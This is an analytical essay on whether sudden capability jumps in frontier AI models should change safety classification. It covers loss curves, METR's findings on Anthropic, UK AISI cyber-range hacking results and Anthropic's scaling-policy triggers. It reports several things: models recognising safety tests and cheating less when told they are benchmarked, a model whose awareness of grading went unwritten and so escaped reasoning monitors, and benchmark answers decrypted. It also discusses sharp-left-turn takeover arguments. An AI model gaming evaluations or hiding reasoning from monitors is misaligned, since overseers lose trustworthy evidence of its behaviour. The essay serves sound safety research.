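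Commenters have proposed several explanations for the rest. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that the default assumption should be a backlog. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. It could then use its untapped computing power to train a few larger models in quick succession. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw does not claim that the backlog explanation is certain.

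If it did, the decline should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog and the spare computing power. The average over the whole period may then be a better guide to the future than either line. Combining the two gives a fall of between 0.04 and 0.05 a year, about double the old rate and less than a third of the new one.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute instead of date. That would help to separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods. If the 2026 models lie on the earlier models' curve, larger training runs explain their lower loss, but if they lie below it, OpenAI has also learned to reach a lower loss with the same compute.

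Mowshowitz raises the possibility that a change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, has distorted the figures. Loss is an average per token. Suppose a model's losses on a passage add up to 200. Over 250 tokens, the average is 0.80. A tokenizer with longer tokens might produce 230, and the average would rise to 0.87 although the model predicts the passage equally well. OpenAI adopted a new tokenizer with GPT-4o in 2024. If OpenAI's figures do not correct for the change, they could understate progress after GPT-4 and make the early line too flat. That would exaggerate the contrast with 2026, but a switch in 2024 cannot have caused loss to fall two years later.

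The sample of code is also small, as OpenAI admits. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts it. Chance alone is unlikely to produce steady improvement across successive models that all predict the same code. A bias towards code is a more plausible explanation. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training text as one of the unglamorous choices that still produce gains, and a developer that raised this share could lower its model's loss on code without improving the model as much at anything else.

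Anthropic's figures give some support to the backlog explanation. In December, Kaplan published the company's loss curve in reply to Pachocki. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. The companies used different text, so the two curves cannot show which company is ahead. But they suggest that OpenAI's break was sharper partly because its loss had been fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's had kept falling.

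### Why capability scores did not break at the same time

If base models suddenly began improving several times as fast, capability scores should accelerate too. But METR found no break at that time in either ECI or its own METR Capability Index (MCI), which appears in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026).

On December 5, three METR researchers suggested an explanation, which Techkoll summarises. A model's benchmark score depends both on how well it predicts the next token and on how effectively it uses a long output, for example to try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. Both indices let models write at length before answering, whereas pretraining loss measures only next-token prediction. If OpenAI's progress came mostly from better use of long outputs in some years and more from better prediction in others, loss and capability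 would not improve in step. GPT-4o and o3 are consistent with this explanation, since they had nearly the same loss but scored 22 points apart.

An index could hide the change. Suppose a company's score rises by 16 points in one year, with 2 points from better prediction and 14 from better use of output tokens. The next year it rises by 16 points again, with 10 from better prediction and 6 from better use of output tokens. Loss falls much faster in the second year, but the index continues in a straight line.

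As the example shows, the explanation's weak point is that it requires one source of progress to slow down by about as much as the other speeds up. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis, in a type of note that it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. Alternatively, the indices may have accelerated by too little to detect yet. If the pace had risen from 16 to 24 points a year in February, the best score by November would be only six points above the old trend, less than the width of Gemini 3 Pro's interval.

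### Anthropic: one jump, a new slope or both

Between mid-August and late October, Anthropic let METR researchers examine internal benchmark and training data and interview staff. In findings published on November 5, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives the figures behind this judgement. METR estimated that progress on AECI, Anthropic's version of ECI, had accelerated by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method matters about as much as noise in the data. For its broader judgement, METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. It also warned that Anthropic's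 models might be overfitted to the benchmarks, and that the company's slow progress in earlier years might make the recent pace look more dramatic.

METR is even less certain about the cause. It estimated that help from AI might account for about 80% of the acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, some employees put the speed-up as high as twelvefold, but METR gave those answers little weight because people had not thought about them for long. METR found that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It also noted that AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact training work independently.

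Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic could decline requests for information and redact anything that was not public. METR kept the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's conclusions depended on it, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even full disclosure might not have settled the matter, because METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR does not accept payment for such work, though companies it works with give it access to models and free use of them. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to be low,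 but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The published AECI chart has only a few points after the break, and readers have drawn different lines through them. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew the chart in several ways, assuming that one unnamed, high-scoring model belonged to Mythos, a family of models larger than Anthropic's previous largest. METR had argued against explaining the data by a jump alone. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also matched the data quite well.

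The difficulty is easy to reproduce. METR's faster line rises by about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15. Here are three invented histories that reach the same score after a year:

| History | Gain after 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump of 14 points, then 15 a year | 21.5 | 29 | 44 |
| No jump, 29 a year | 14.5 | 29 | 58 |
| Jump of 4.5 points, then 24.5 a year | 16.8 | 29 | 53.5 |

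At six months, the history with only a jump is well above the other two, so a handful of models might be enough to reject it. The other two are barely two points apart, which is about the difference between versions of what dprkay took to be the same model. After two years, they are still only 4.5 points apart.

A developer planning safeguards would want to know which history is true, because the expected gain over the second year ranges from 15 to 29 points depending on the answer. It would have to plan before there was enough data to tell.

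Another dispute is whether Anthropic's acceleration was new to the field. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist breaks down ECI by company and finds that the industry-wide speed-up of 2024 was mostly OpenAI's, with none in Anthropic's models at that time. Anthropic's break came in late 2025 and looks similar, with progress becoming about twice as fast and then continuing in a roughly straight line. Each company therefore accelerated once. The frontier is not moving at four times its original pace, as it would be if its pace had doubled twice.

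nostalgebraist asks why the second break should not have the same cause as the first, namely large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which would simply have reached Anthropic later. Nobody attributed OpenAI's break in 2024 to help from AI agents, because the agents of that time were too weak. METR's findings leave some room for this view, since it thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the gains of late 2025.

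If Anthropic was adopting a method that OpenAI already had, its new pace should hold steady or slow as the method matures, whereas the pace should keep increasing if AI is doing more and more of the research. Little more than a year of sparse data is not yet enough to distinguish these two explanations, and much of the evidence that might help is redacted.

### A hacking test that went from never to always

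The clearest recent evidence of a jump in a dangerous ability comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. It has models attack simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had never compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI reclassified that summer, compromised it in every completed run without human help. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did the same at a median cost of $168.

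The network was hardened, and the institute had not deliberately planted a way in. Both successful models did original security research to get through it. The test was otherwise easier than a real attack. OpenAI's safeguards were off, and no defenders were watching the network or responding. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The institute still says the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

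The setup error gave the models part of their access, which makes the absolute result less impressive. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is still sound if Sol was given the same access. Otherwise, the error accounts for some of the apparent jump.

The scoring rule may account for more, because it gives no credit for a partly completed attack. Tests of narrower skills show much smaller differences between the two models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, reports that Astra's average success rate was 100% on individual network-attack tasks (against 94% for Sol), 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws (against 85%), and 52% on avoiding detection (against 51%).

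As with the invented 50-step attack, chaining such tasks together could turn these differences into something like the institute's result. If an attack has 20 independent steps, a model that completes each step 85% of the time has a 4% chance of completing the attack and a two-in-three chance of failing ten runs in a row. At 99% per step, its chance of completing the attack is 82%. Average success over separate tasks is not the same as the reliability of steps in one attack, so this calculation shows only that a fairly modest improvement could be enough to produce such a result.

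Results from one of the institute's easier ranges, a corporate network with a 32-step attack, show the intermediate stage. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in three attempts out of ten, as did OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that a later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six. If every step were equally hard, raising the reliability per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would be enough to double the success rate. The improvement might also be due to chance, since two equally good models given ten attempts each would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

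Two facts suggest that the scoring doesn't explain the whole jump. First, Irregular's narrower tests can't measure improvement beyond a score of 100%, so a gap of 6 or 15 points could understate how much Astra improved. Second, Astra had to do original research to break into the institute's network. If the attack depended on one previously unknown flaw that Sol could not find, Sol's reliability on the other steps hardly mattered. The improvement would then be a real jump in one skill, and it would still appear if the test gave partial credit.

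In Irregular's tests, Astra consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a variety of targets, but it did not succeed against fully hardened ones. Its success rate therefore depends on the target as well as on the scoring, and the jump might have appeared at an earlier or later model if the test range had slightly weaker or stronger defences.

Comparing how far Sol got in each failed run would be the best way to tell these explanations apart. If Sol usually completed most of the attack and failed at a different point each time, the scoring rule probably accounts for much of the jump. If it always stopped at the same obstacle, Astra probably gained an ability that Sol lacked.

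## Whether a jump makes a model a different kind of system

Even if Astra did gain an ability that Sol lacked, the argument for reclassification holds only if that ability makes Astra a different kind of system, or at least makes safety evidence from Sol a poor guide to Astra. "Different kind" has one meaning in physics, a stricter one in complexity science and a practical one in safety testing, and a jump can meet one of these definitions without meeting the others.

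### More is different

A large collection of simple parts can have properties that none of the parts has. The slogan for this idea, "More Is Different", is the title of a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. In *Emergence*, McKenzie (2025) treats this kind of novelty as the defining feature of emergence and gives the example of a lump of gold, which is shiny even though a single gold atom is not.

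That definition compares a whole with its parts, but the argument for reclassification compares one whole model with another. Nearly everything a language model does is emergent by McKenzie's test, because no single artificial neuron can write a sentence. Havlík (2025) defends roughly this view in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, arguing that neural networks show genuine emergence, as physical and biological systems do, because an ability such as recognising cats belongs to the whole network. But this is equally true of GPT-3 and Astra, so it is no reason to put them in different categories.

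An abrupt change need not be a change of kind, even in phase changes, which look more relevant because they separate two states of the same substance. When water boils at ordinary pressure, its density drops suddenly. But raising the pressure far enough, heating the water and then lowering the pressure can turn the same liquid into vapour without any sudden change. McKenzie concludes that liquid and gas differ only in degree. Conversely, glass gains new properties as it cools without an abrupt change.

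Some jumps between models resemble boiling, in that whether the change is sudden depends on how it is brought about. Water boils abruptly at ordinary pressure, but above its critical pressure it changes gradually from liquid to gas as it is heated. Similarly, a skill that appears suddenly in a larger model might have developed gradually in the smaller one with longer training.

### A simpler description of the inside

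Krakauer and colleagues say a system has emergent properties when a new, shorter description of it can still predict what it will do. Novelty alone does not meet this standard. Someone could describe a fluid by tracking the position and momentum of every molecule, but a few bulk quantities such as pressure are enough to predict its behavior. They take Anderson's "different" to refer to these new quantities. In a neural network, they would look for a compact internal mechanism that explains the new performance, and would not treat a higher score as sufficient, however suddenly it arrived.

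An unfinished computer program may do nothing useful until a programmer adds the last piece. Its performance then jumps, although the rest of the program hasn't changed. Baherwani and colleagues found something similar in a patching test on language models, where new attention patterns supplied most of what an earlier checkpoint had lacked.

The grokking network is a better candidate for a change of kind, because a single compact method replaced its memorised answers. Even in that network, most of the internal change came before the visible jump.

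The evidence is less complete for language models. Krakauer and colleagues discuss OthelloGPT, a small transformer that learned from lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and formed an internal representation of the board. Another study described that representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, and there was only weak evidence that the network used the representation to predict moves.

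Finding such a mechanism in a frontier model would not by itself justify stricter safeguards. A compact description makes a system easier to predict and control, which is why engineers can build bridges without using quantum mechanics. A model that replaced many special rules with one simple method might be easier to oversee than its predecessor.

### Whether the old evidence still holds

In practice, a developer needs to know how well evidence from the old model covers the new one. This is a matter of degree. If a model shows no dangerous behaviour in n independent tests, the tester can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n. For a successor that nobody has tested yet,

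successor's rate ≤ 3/n + d,

where d is the largest plausible difference between the two models. After 600 clean tests, the first term is 0.5%. If d is also half a percentage point, the old tests still support a limit of 1%. If d could be 50 points, they are almost worthless. Sol and Astra differed by even more than that in how often they attacked the surrounding infrastructure.

A jump in capability is a reason to suspect that d is large, and the strength of that reason depends on the type of old evidence. Inability evidence shows that a model cannot do something harmful, such as write a working exploit. Behaviour evidence shows that the model could do it but doesn't. Safeguard evidence shows that something outside the model, such as a filter or a monitor, would stop an attempt.

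The strongest argument that a jump makes a model a different kind of system is that one new ability can undermine every safeguard that assumed the model lacked it. If a model learns to break out of a sealed test environment, testers have to assess the new threat and reconsider every safeguard that relied on the seal. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) gives a milder example from a benchmark of hard web searches. In some cases the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers, so encryption was no longer a reliable safeguard.

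An ability to recognise tests may undermine risk assessment the most, because it weakens evidence from a model's behaviour about every danger at once. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for not reporting Claude Haiku 4.5's full results on a set of test scenarios that might lead a model to attempt blackmail or murder, or to frame someone for a crime. Anthropic had published results from the same set for earlier models, but Haiku 4.5 wrote that it was in a test so often that the company no longer trusted the results to represent real behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that, for the same reason, declined to assess a frontier model's alignment.

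The formula gives a sense of the cost. Suppose a model always behaves well in tests that it recognises. Only the other tests then say anything about its behaviour in real use:

| Share of 600 tests that the model recognises | Tests that still count | 95% limit on the rate of bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 600 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 300 | 1% |
| 90% | 60 | 5% |
| 99% | 6 | 39% |

(The last limit comes from the exact formula because 3/n is too rough for so few tests.) As recognition rises steadily, the tests lose little of their value at first and almost all of it by the end. The model at the bottom of the table is a different kind of system for a tester's purposes, even if its recognition rose without a jump.

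### Do models start recognising tests suddenly?

This ability is usually called evaluation awareness. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, measured it in 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. They used probes, which are simple calculations that use a network's internal activity to classify a prompt as coming from a test or from ordinary use. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random prompt of one type above a random prompt of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores rose smoothly with model size, and the researchers suggested that this would make the ability predictable in larger models.

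They had left out Alibaba's Qwen models, which did not fit the pattern, because they suspected contamination. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, included them, checked whether they had memorised the prompts and found no sign of it. Across six sizes of Qwen 2.5, the probe's score rose from 0.71 to 0.79, fell to 0.69 in the 7-billion-parameter model and then partly recovered. In Google's Gemma 2 family, the score fell with every increase in size.

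The signal was clearest in the last layers of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and in the first few layers of the 14-billion-parameter one, but its score fell only from 0.79 to 0.75. Manek warns that a probe shows where information is easy to read but not where the network uses it. Still, this looks like a large internal change without a jump in the score.

Training seems to matter more than size. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 open models to classify transcripts as tests or real use. A tenfold increase in parameters added about 0.07 to the score, whereas instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, added 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. If the size trend held, a gain of 0.17 would require a model about 270 times as large. Forecasts based only on size could therefore be badly wrong when a developer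 changes its training methods.

The same study found that a model's skill at spotting tests was mostly unrelated to other measures of evaluation awareness. Models complied with 18.0% of harmful requests on average. The figure fell to 13.2% when the prompt added that a grader would assess the answer and to 12.2% when the prompt added that the situation was real, so the models were not simply behaving better under observation.

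Reports comparing successive releases describe more dramatic changes. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* describes that model as dramatically better than its predecessors at recognising tests. According to Fortune (2025), Apollo Research, one of the model's outside testers, could not rule out that this partly explained its low rates of deception. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to near the American level within a few months. These models included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*).

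Evaluation awareness can also rise in a model that is not at the frontier. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model wrote about being in a test significantly more than earlier models did, although Anthropic already had more capable models. A trigger based only on jumps in capability could easily have missed this.

The most direct evidence of a sudden change in behaviour comes from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which tested models in a programming environment that tempted them to cheat. Adding one line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. This comparison covers a single environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

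Another measure of the same release suggests a smaller change. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2, which it released alongside Fable 5.2, for signs that awareness of being tested had influenced a choice. It found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts, against 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company said little about how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, readers can't correct the other safety results for the effect of this awareness.

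*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared the decisions of six models in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results if the description was right and worsened them if it was wrong. The line that peralice added told the model both that it was in a test and what the benchmark measured. Fable 5.2 may therefore have become better mainly at working out a test's purpose or acting on it.

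OpenAI also says its newer models increasingly detect tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). I think there is good evidence that test detection has risen across releases, but the evidence that it rises in jumps comes mostly from a few comparisons between neighbouring models.

There is less evidence about readable reasoning, which matters because many monitors read what a model writes before it acts. Digital Applied (2026) summarises Anthropic's findings from training Fable 5 on programming tasks where cheating the grader was a high risk. In about 24% of episodes, the model showed internal signs of awareness that it was being graded, but it almost never wrote this down, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed nearly all of these episodes. Yet Sonnet 5, from the same month, wrote about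 tests more than earlier models had. The two results come from different settings and do not show a trend, either abrupt or gradual.

### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a much more sweeping claim in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects a "sharp left turn", when an AI system starts to generalise so far beyond its training that it can master fields such as physics and bioengineering. He predicts that its capabilities will carry over to these fields but the training that kept it under control will not.

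Soares argues that many different tasks teach the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking, much as counting any kind of object teaches the same arithmetic. Training therefore tends to produce general skill from many starting points, and nothing pushes a system as strongly towards the goals its developers want. General skill also works against restrictions, because most goals are easier to achieve if nobody can switch the system off. Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but humans invented contraception once they could reason about reproduction.

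Soares imagines a company that concludes alignment is easy because its systems accept shutdown and answer moral questions well in every test. After the turn, those results are no guide to how the systems will behave. In the formula, d has no useful upper limit, however many tests the company ran earlier.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disputes a similar argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano agrees that AI could permanently disempower humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup, and that there may be little time between weak systems and very strong ones. But he sees no reason developers would have to rely on safety training to hold across a drastic gap in intelligence, because they can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually rises and study failures in weaker systems first. He also expects that before any AI can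 design molecular machines, other AIs will have done something slightly less impressive.

Christiano also thinks that animal breeding is a better analogy than natural selection, because developers choose what to select for. He expects that humans bred for friendliness would probably be friendly across today's range of human abilities, though this might break down far beyond that range. Evidence from weaker systems would then be a useful guide to somewhat more capable systems but an unreliable one to far more capable systems.

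Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5 says that its more capable models scored better on alignment. This fits Christiano's view, but it does not count against Soares, who predicted that such scores would improve before a sharp left turn and create false confidence. Soares says his mind could be changed by a technical understanding of intelligence or by seeing AI pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp turn, but he does not specify the thresholds. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much an AI system works autonomously rather than under supervision.

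Christiano's view gives a better reason than Soares's to pay attention to a jump. If Christiano is right, safety depends on taking steps small enough to check, so an unexpectedly large step is a good reason to stop and check. On Soares's view, a stricter category with the same kinds of tests and training would probably not help much after the turn.

### What survives in four cases

After a jump, it is more useful to ask which evidence about a model no longer holds than whether the model is a new kind of system, because even agreement that it is would not show the developer which safeguard to add. A model that has learned to write exploits may need filters and better protection for its weights. One that has learned to recognise tests needs more realistic tests and monitoring in real use, and a better filter would not make its old test results reliable.

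GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition is an example of a harmless jump. Calculators have long been better than people at arithmetic without needing a risk category. The jump gave no reason to discard earlier evidence that the model could not give, say, advice on poisons, because poor arithmetic was not what had prevented it. Evidence that a model can't cause a particular harm still holds after a jump if that harm doesn't depend on the new skill. The developer should still repeat its main behaviour tests, as it would for any new model, because the larger model may also have changed in ways that the addition test doesn't measure.

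**A dangerous jump.** On one test of finding and exploiting software flaws, Anthropic's Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8.8%, according to Data Science Dojo. On a test of recreating known flaws, the gap was only 83.8% to 78.1%. (The two models belong to different families, and Anthropic (2026) had already described an earlier Mythos model as a "striking leap" over Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks, so the jump may have come before Mythos 5.)

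Opus 4.8's failures on the first test are no reassurance about Mythos 5, and any security measure that relied on the model being unable to write exploits needs to be reassessed. However, Fable 5, the version of the model for general use, passes requests in high-risk fields such as cybersecurity to Opus 4.8, so Opus 4.8's results still apply directly to those requests.

The remaining danger is that the system fails to hand over a request. Evidence from an earlier filter about how often this happens may still apply, because the miss rate depends mostly on what users write. But if success rates in real use matched the test, each missed request would be ten times as likely to produce a working exploit, so the miss rate would have to fall tenfold to keep the risk the same.

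A model can reach a dangerous level of capability gradually. Suppose a developer moves from 9% to 89% on the same test over ten releases, gaining eight points each time. By the last release, evidence from the first that the model couldn't do something is as obsolete as it would be after a single jump. The blog Astral Codex Ten compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous but unsuitable for skiing.

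When a model's capabilities improve gradually, test results from an early release become a weaker guide to later ones, because small changes in behaviour can add up. Suppose the first model passed all 600 tests, which puts an upper limit of 0.5% on its rate of bad behaviour, and each later release might raise that rate by up to half a percentage point. After ten releases the limit is 5.5%, although no single step looked important. Results from the latest predecessor are still a fair guide. The developer also has a series of models that shows how behaviour changed as the skill improved, which a sudden jump would not provide.

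A model's score can jump because of better tools. According to Anthropic's system card, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 74.01% on BrowseComp as a single agent and 82.07% as several agents working together. The model's weights are the same in both cases, so anything researchers have learned by examining the network still holds. Its answers to simple prompts without tools should also be unchanged.

Evidence that a single agent cannot do a task does not apply to a team of agents, which may be able to do it. Evidence about how a single agent behaves is doubtful wherever agents can now act for longer or with less supervision. Safeguards also need new tests, because a monitor that reads one agent's work could miss a harmful task that several agents have divided between them.

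A developer can also change the safeguards but not the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model, with additional safeguards on Fable for fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Evidence about what the underlying model can do applies to both, but evidence that Fable's extra safeguards block an attack does not apply to Mythos or to stolen weights run without those safeguards.

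## How AI developers' safety frameworks set their triggers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that describes when the company will test a model for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. All three define their risk categories by levels of capability. Each also has rules about change, such as when an improved model needs new tests, and an abrupt jump is most likely to matter under those rules.

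### Anthropic's early rule about effective compute

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, tied testing to effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in method. If a new technique gets the same result with half the arithmetic, it doubles the effective compute of any training run that uses it. Anthropic had to repeat its tests whenever effective compute had risen fourfold since the last round, or after three months of other improvements such as fine-tuning. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the three-month interval to six months because teams had been testing often instead of thoroughly to meet the shorter one, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

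OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind set a goal of testing at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

An interval based on effective compute gets shorter when progress speeds up, unlike one based on the calendar. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months. If it grows 81-fold, the same increase takes less than four months. A surprising test result could not trigger this part of the rule, which depended on effective compute.

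The early policy also required a buffer, so Anthropic's tests had to trigger a warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute away from a dangerous threshold. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. It judged the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that it might need numerical predictions later. Such a buffer works when capabilities grow steadily, but a model whose capabilities jump could pass both the warning level and the dangerous level between two rounds of tests.

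Until 2026, crossing a threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* led to a set standard of protection. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, a model that crossed one of the relevant thresholds moved from AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) to the stronger ASL-3. Anthropic also had to run a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model did not need more protection than ASL-3. This check is useful after a jump because a model that has passed one threshold by a wide margin may have passed the next one too.

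Anthropic weakened one of its triggers in 2024. Its 2023 policy automatically required stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, if a model showed certain signs that it could survive and copy itself without human help. The company later concluded that these abilities, at the level it first described, did not require ASL-3, so it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that leads only to more tests and faster preparation.

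### What version 3 changed

Version 3, a complete rewrite, took effect on February 24, 2026, and Anthropic had revised it four times by July. Version 3.4, in force since July 8, has no compute interval. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers its public models and any internal model whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports.

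Anthropic must publish an extra analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The second is when it finds that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than those models, in which case it must publish the analysis within 30 days.

This is the closest that Anthropic's policy comes to a jump trigger, but it compares the new model with older models, not with a forecast, so a series of small gains can also set it off. If Anthropic analyses one model but not the next five, and each of those five scores five points more than the last, the fifth is 25 points ahead of any model it has analysed. Anthropic must then publish an analysis, and any new safeguards depend on the findings.

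The policy has four capability thresholds:

- A model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage.
- A model could replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind.
- People rely heavily on an AI system and give it access to sensitive assets, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
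- AI systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams.

For models that reach the weapons thresholds, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3. These include classifiers that screen requests and answers, restricted access for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways round the safeguards, and security for the model's weights. For possible sabotage, it promises to describe in its Risk Reports what its models can do, how they tend to behave and how it monitors them.

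None of the four thresholds is specifically about cyberattacks. Anthropic tests hacking skills for its system cards, and it added cybersecurity safeguards to Fable that it left off Mythos, but the policy's thresholds did not require this. A company can evidently apply stricter controls to a model because of a danger that its main framework does not classify.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release may go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to oversee the company. The board and the trust must explicitly approve any decision that depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

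The biggest change in version 3 is to what Anthropic must do when safeguards are not ready. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, notes that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Version 3 separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow unilaterally. It still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. If it has a significant lead over its competitors, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its leading competitors have strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good.

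### A threshold for the pace of research

Anthropic's automated-research threshold has a level trigger and a rate trigger, either of which is sufficient. The level trigger requires that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of what it pays now. The rate trigger requires Anthropic to observe or expect overall AI capability to improve at double the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

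Anthropic uses "double the pace" to mean that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. In its example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that pace would require growth of about 81-fold (9 × 9) a year. Making every researcher twice as productive would not necessarily double the pace, because progress also depends on other things, such as computing power.

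Anthropic tightened the definition in July 2026 to settle a particular case. Suppose a capability index rose by 15 points a year before AI systems helped with research. Easy improvements then run out, and humans alone could manage only 7 points a year, but with AI's help the index rises by 16. AI has more than doubled the pace humans would have managed alone, yet progress is barely faster than before. Anthropic does not count this as crossing the threshold, because the trend may simply continue instead of accelerating. The company wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the creation of better AI systems, and it concedes that this has been hard to define in a workable way.

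A jump in capability does not meet the definition by itself. Mythos Preview scored far above Opus 4.6, and according to *Overview*, a summary of Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, the company's capability index was also rising at 1.86 to 4.3 times its earlier pace, depending on when the acceleration is taken to have begun. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, although it was less confident of this than for any earlier model. It attributed the acceleration to advances by human researchers, and could have decided differently if the same scores had had another cause.

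### The November 2026 determination

By summer 2026, it was a close call whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two and was fairly confident that AI had not caused the 2025 speed-up. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted version. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

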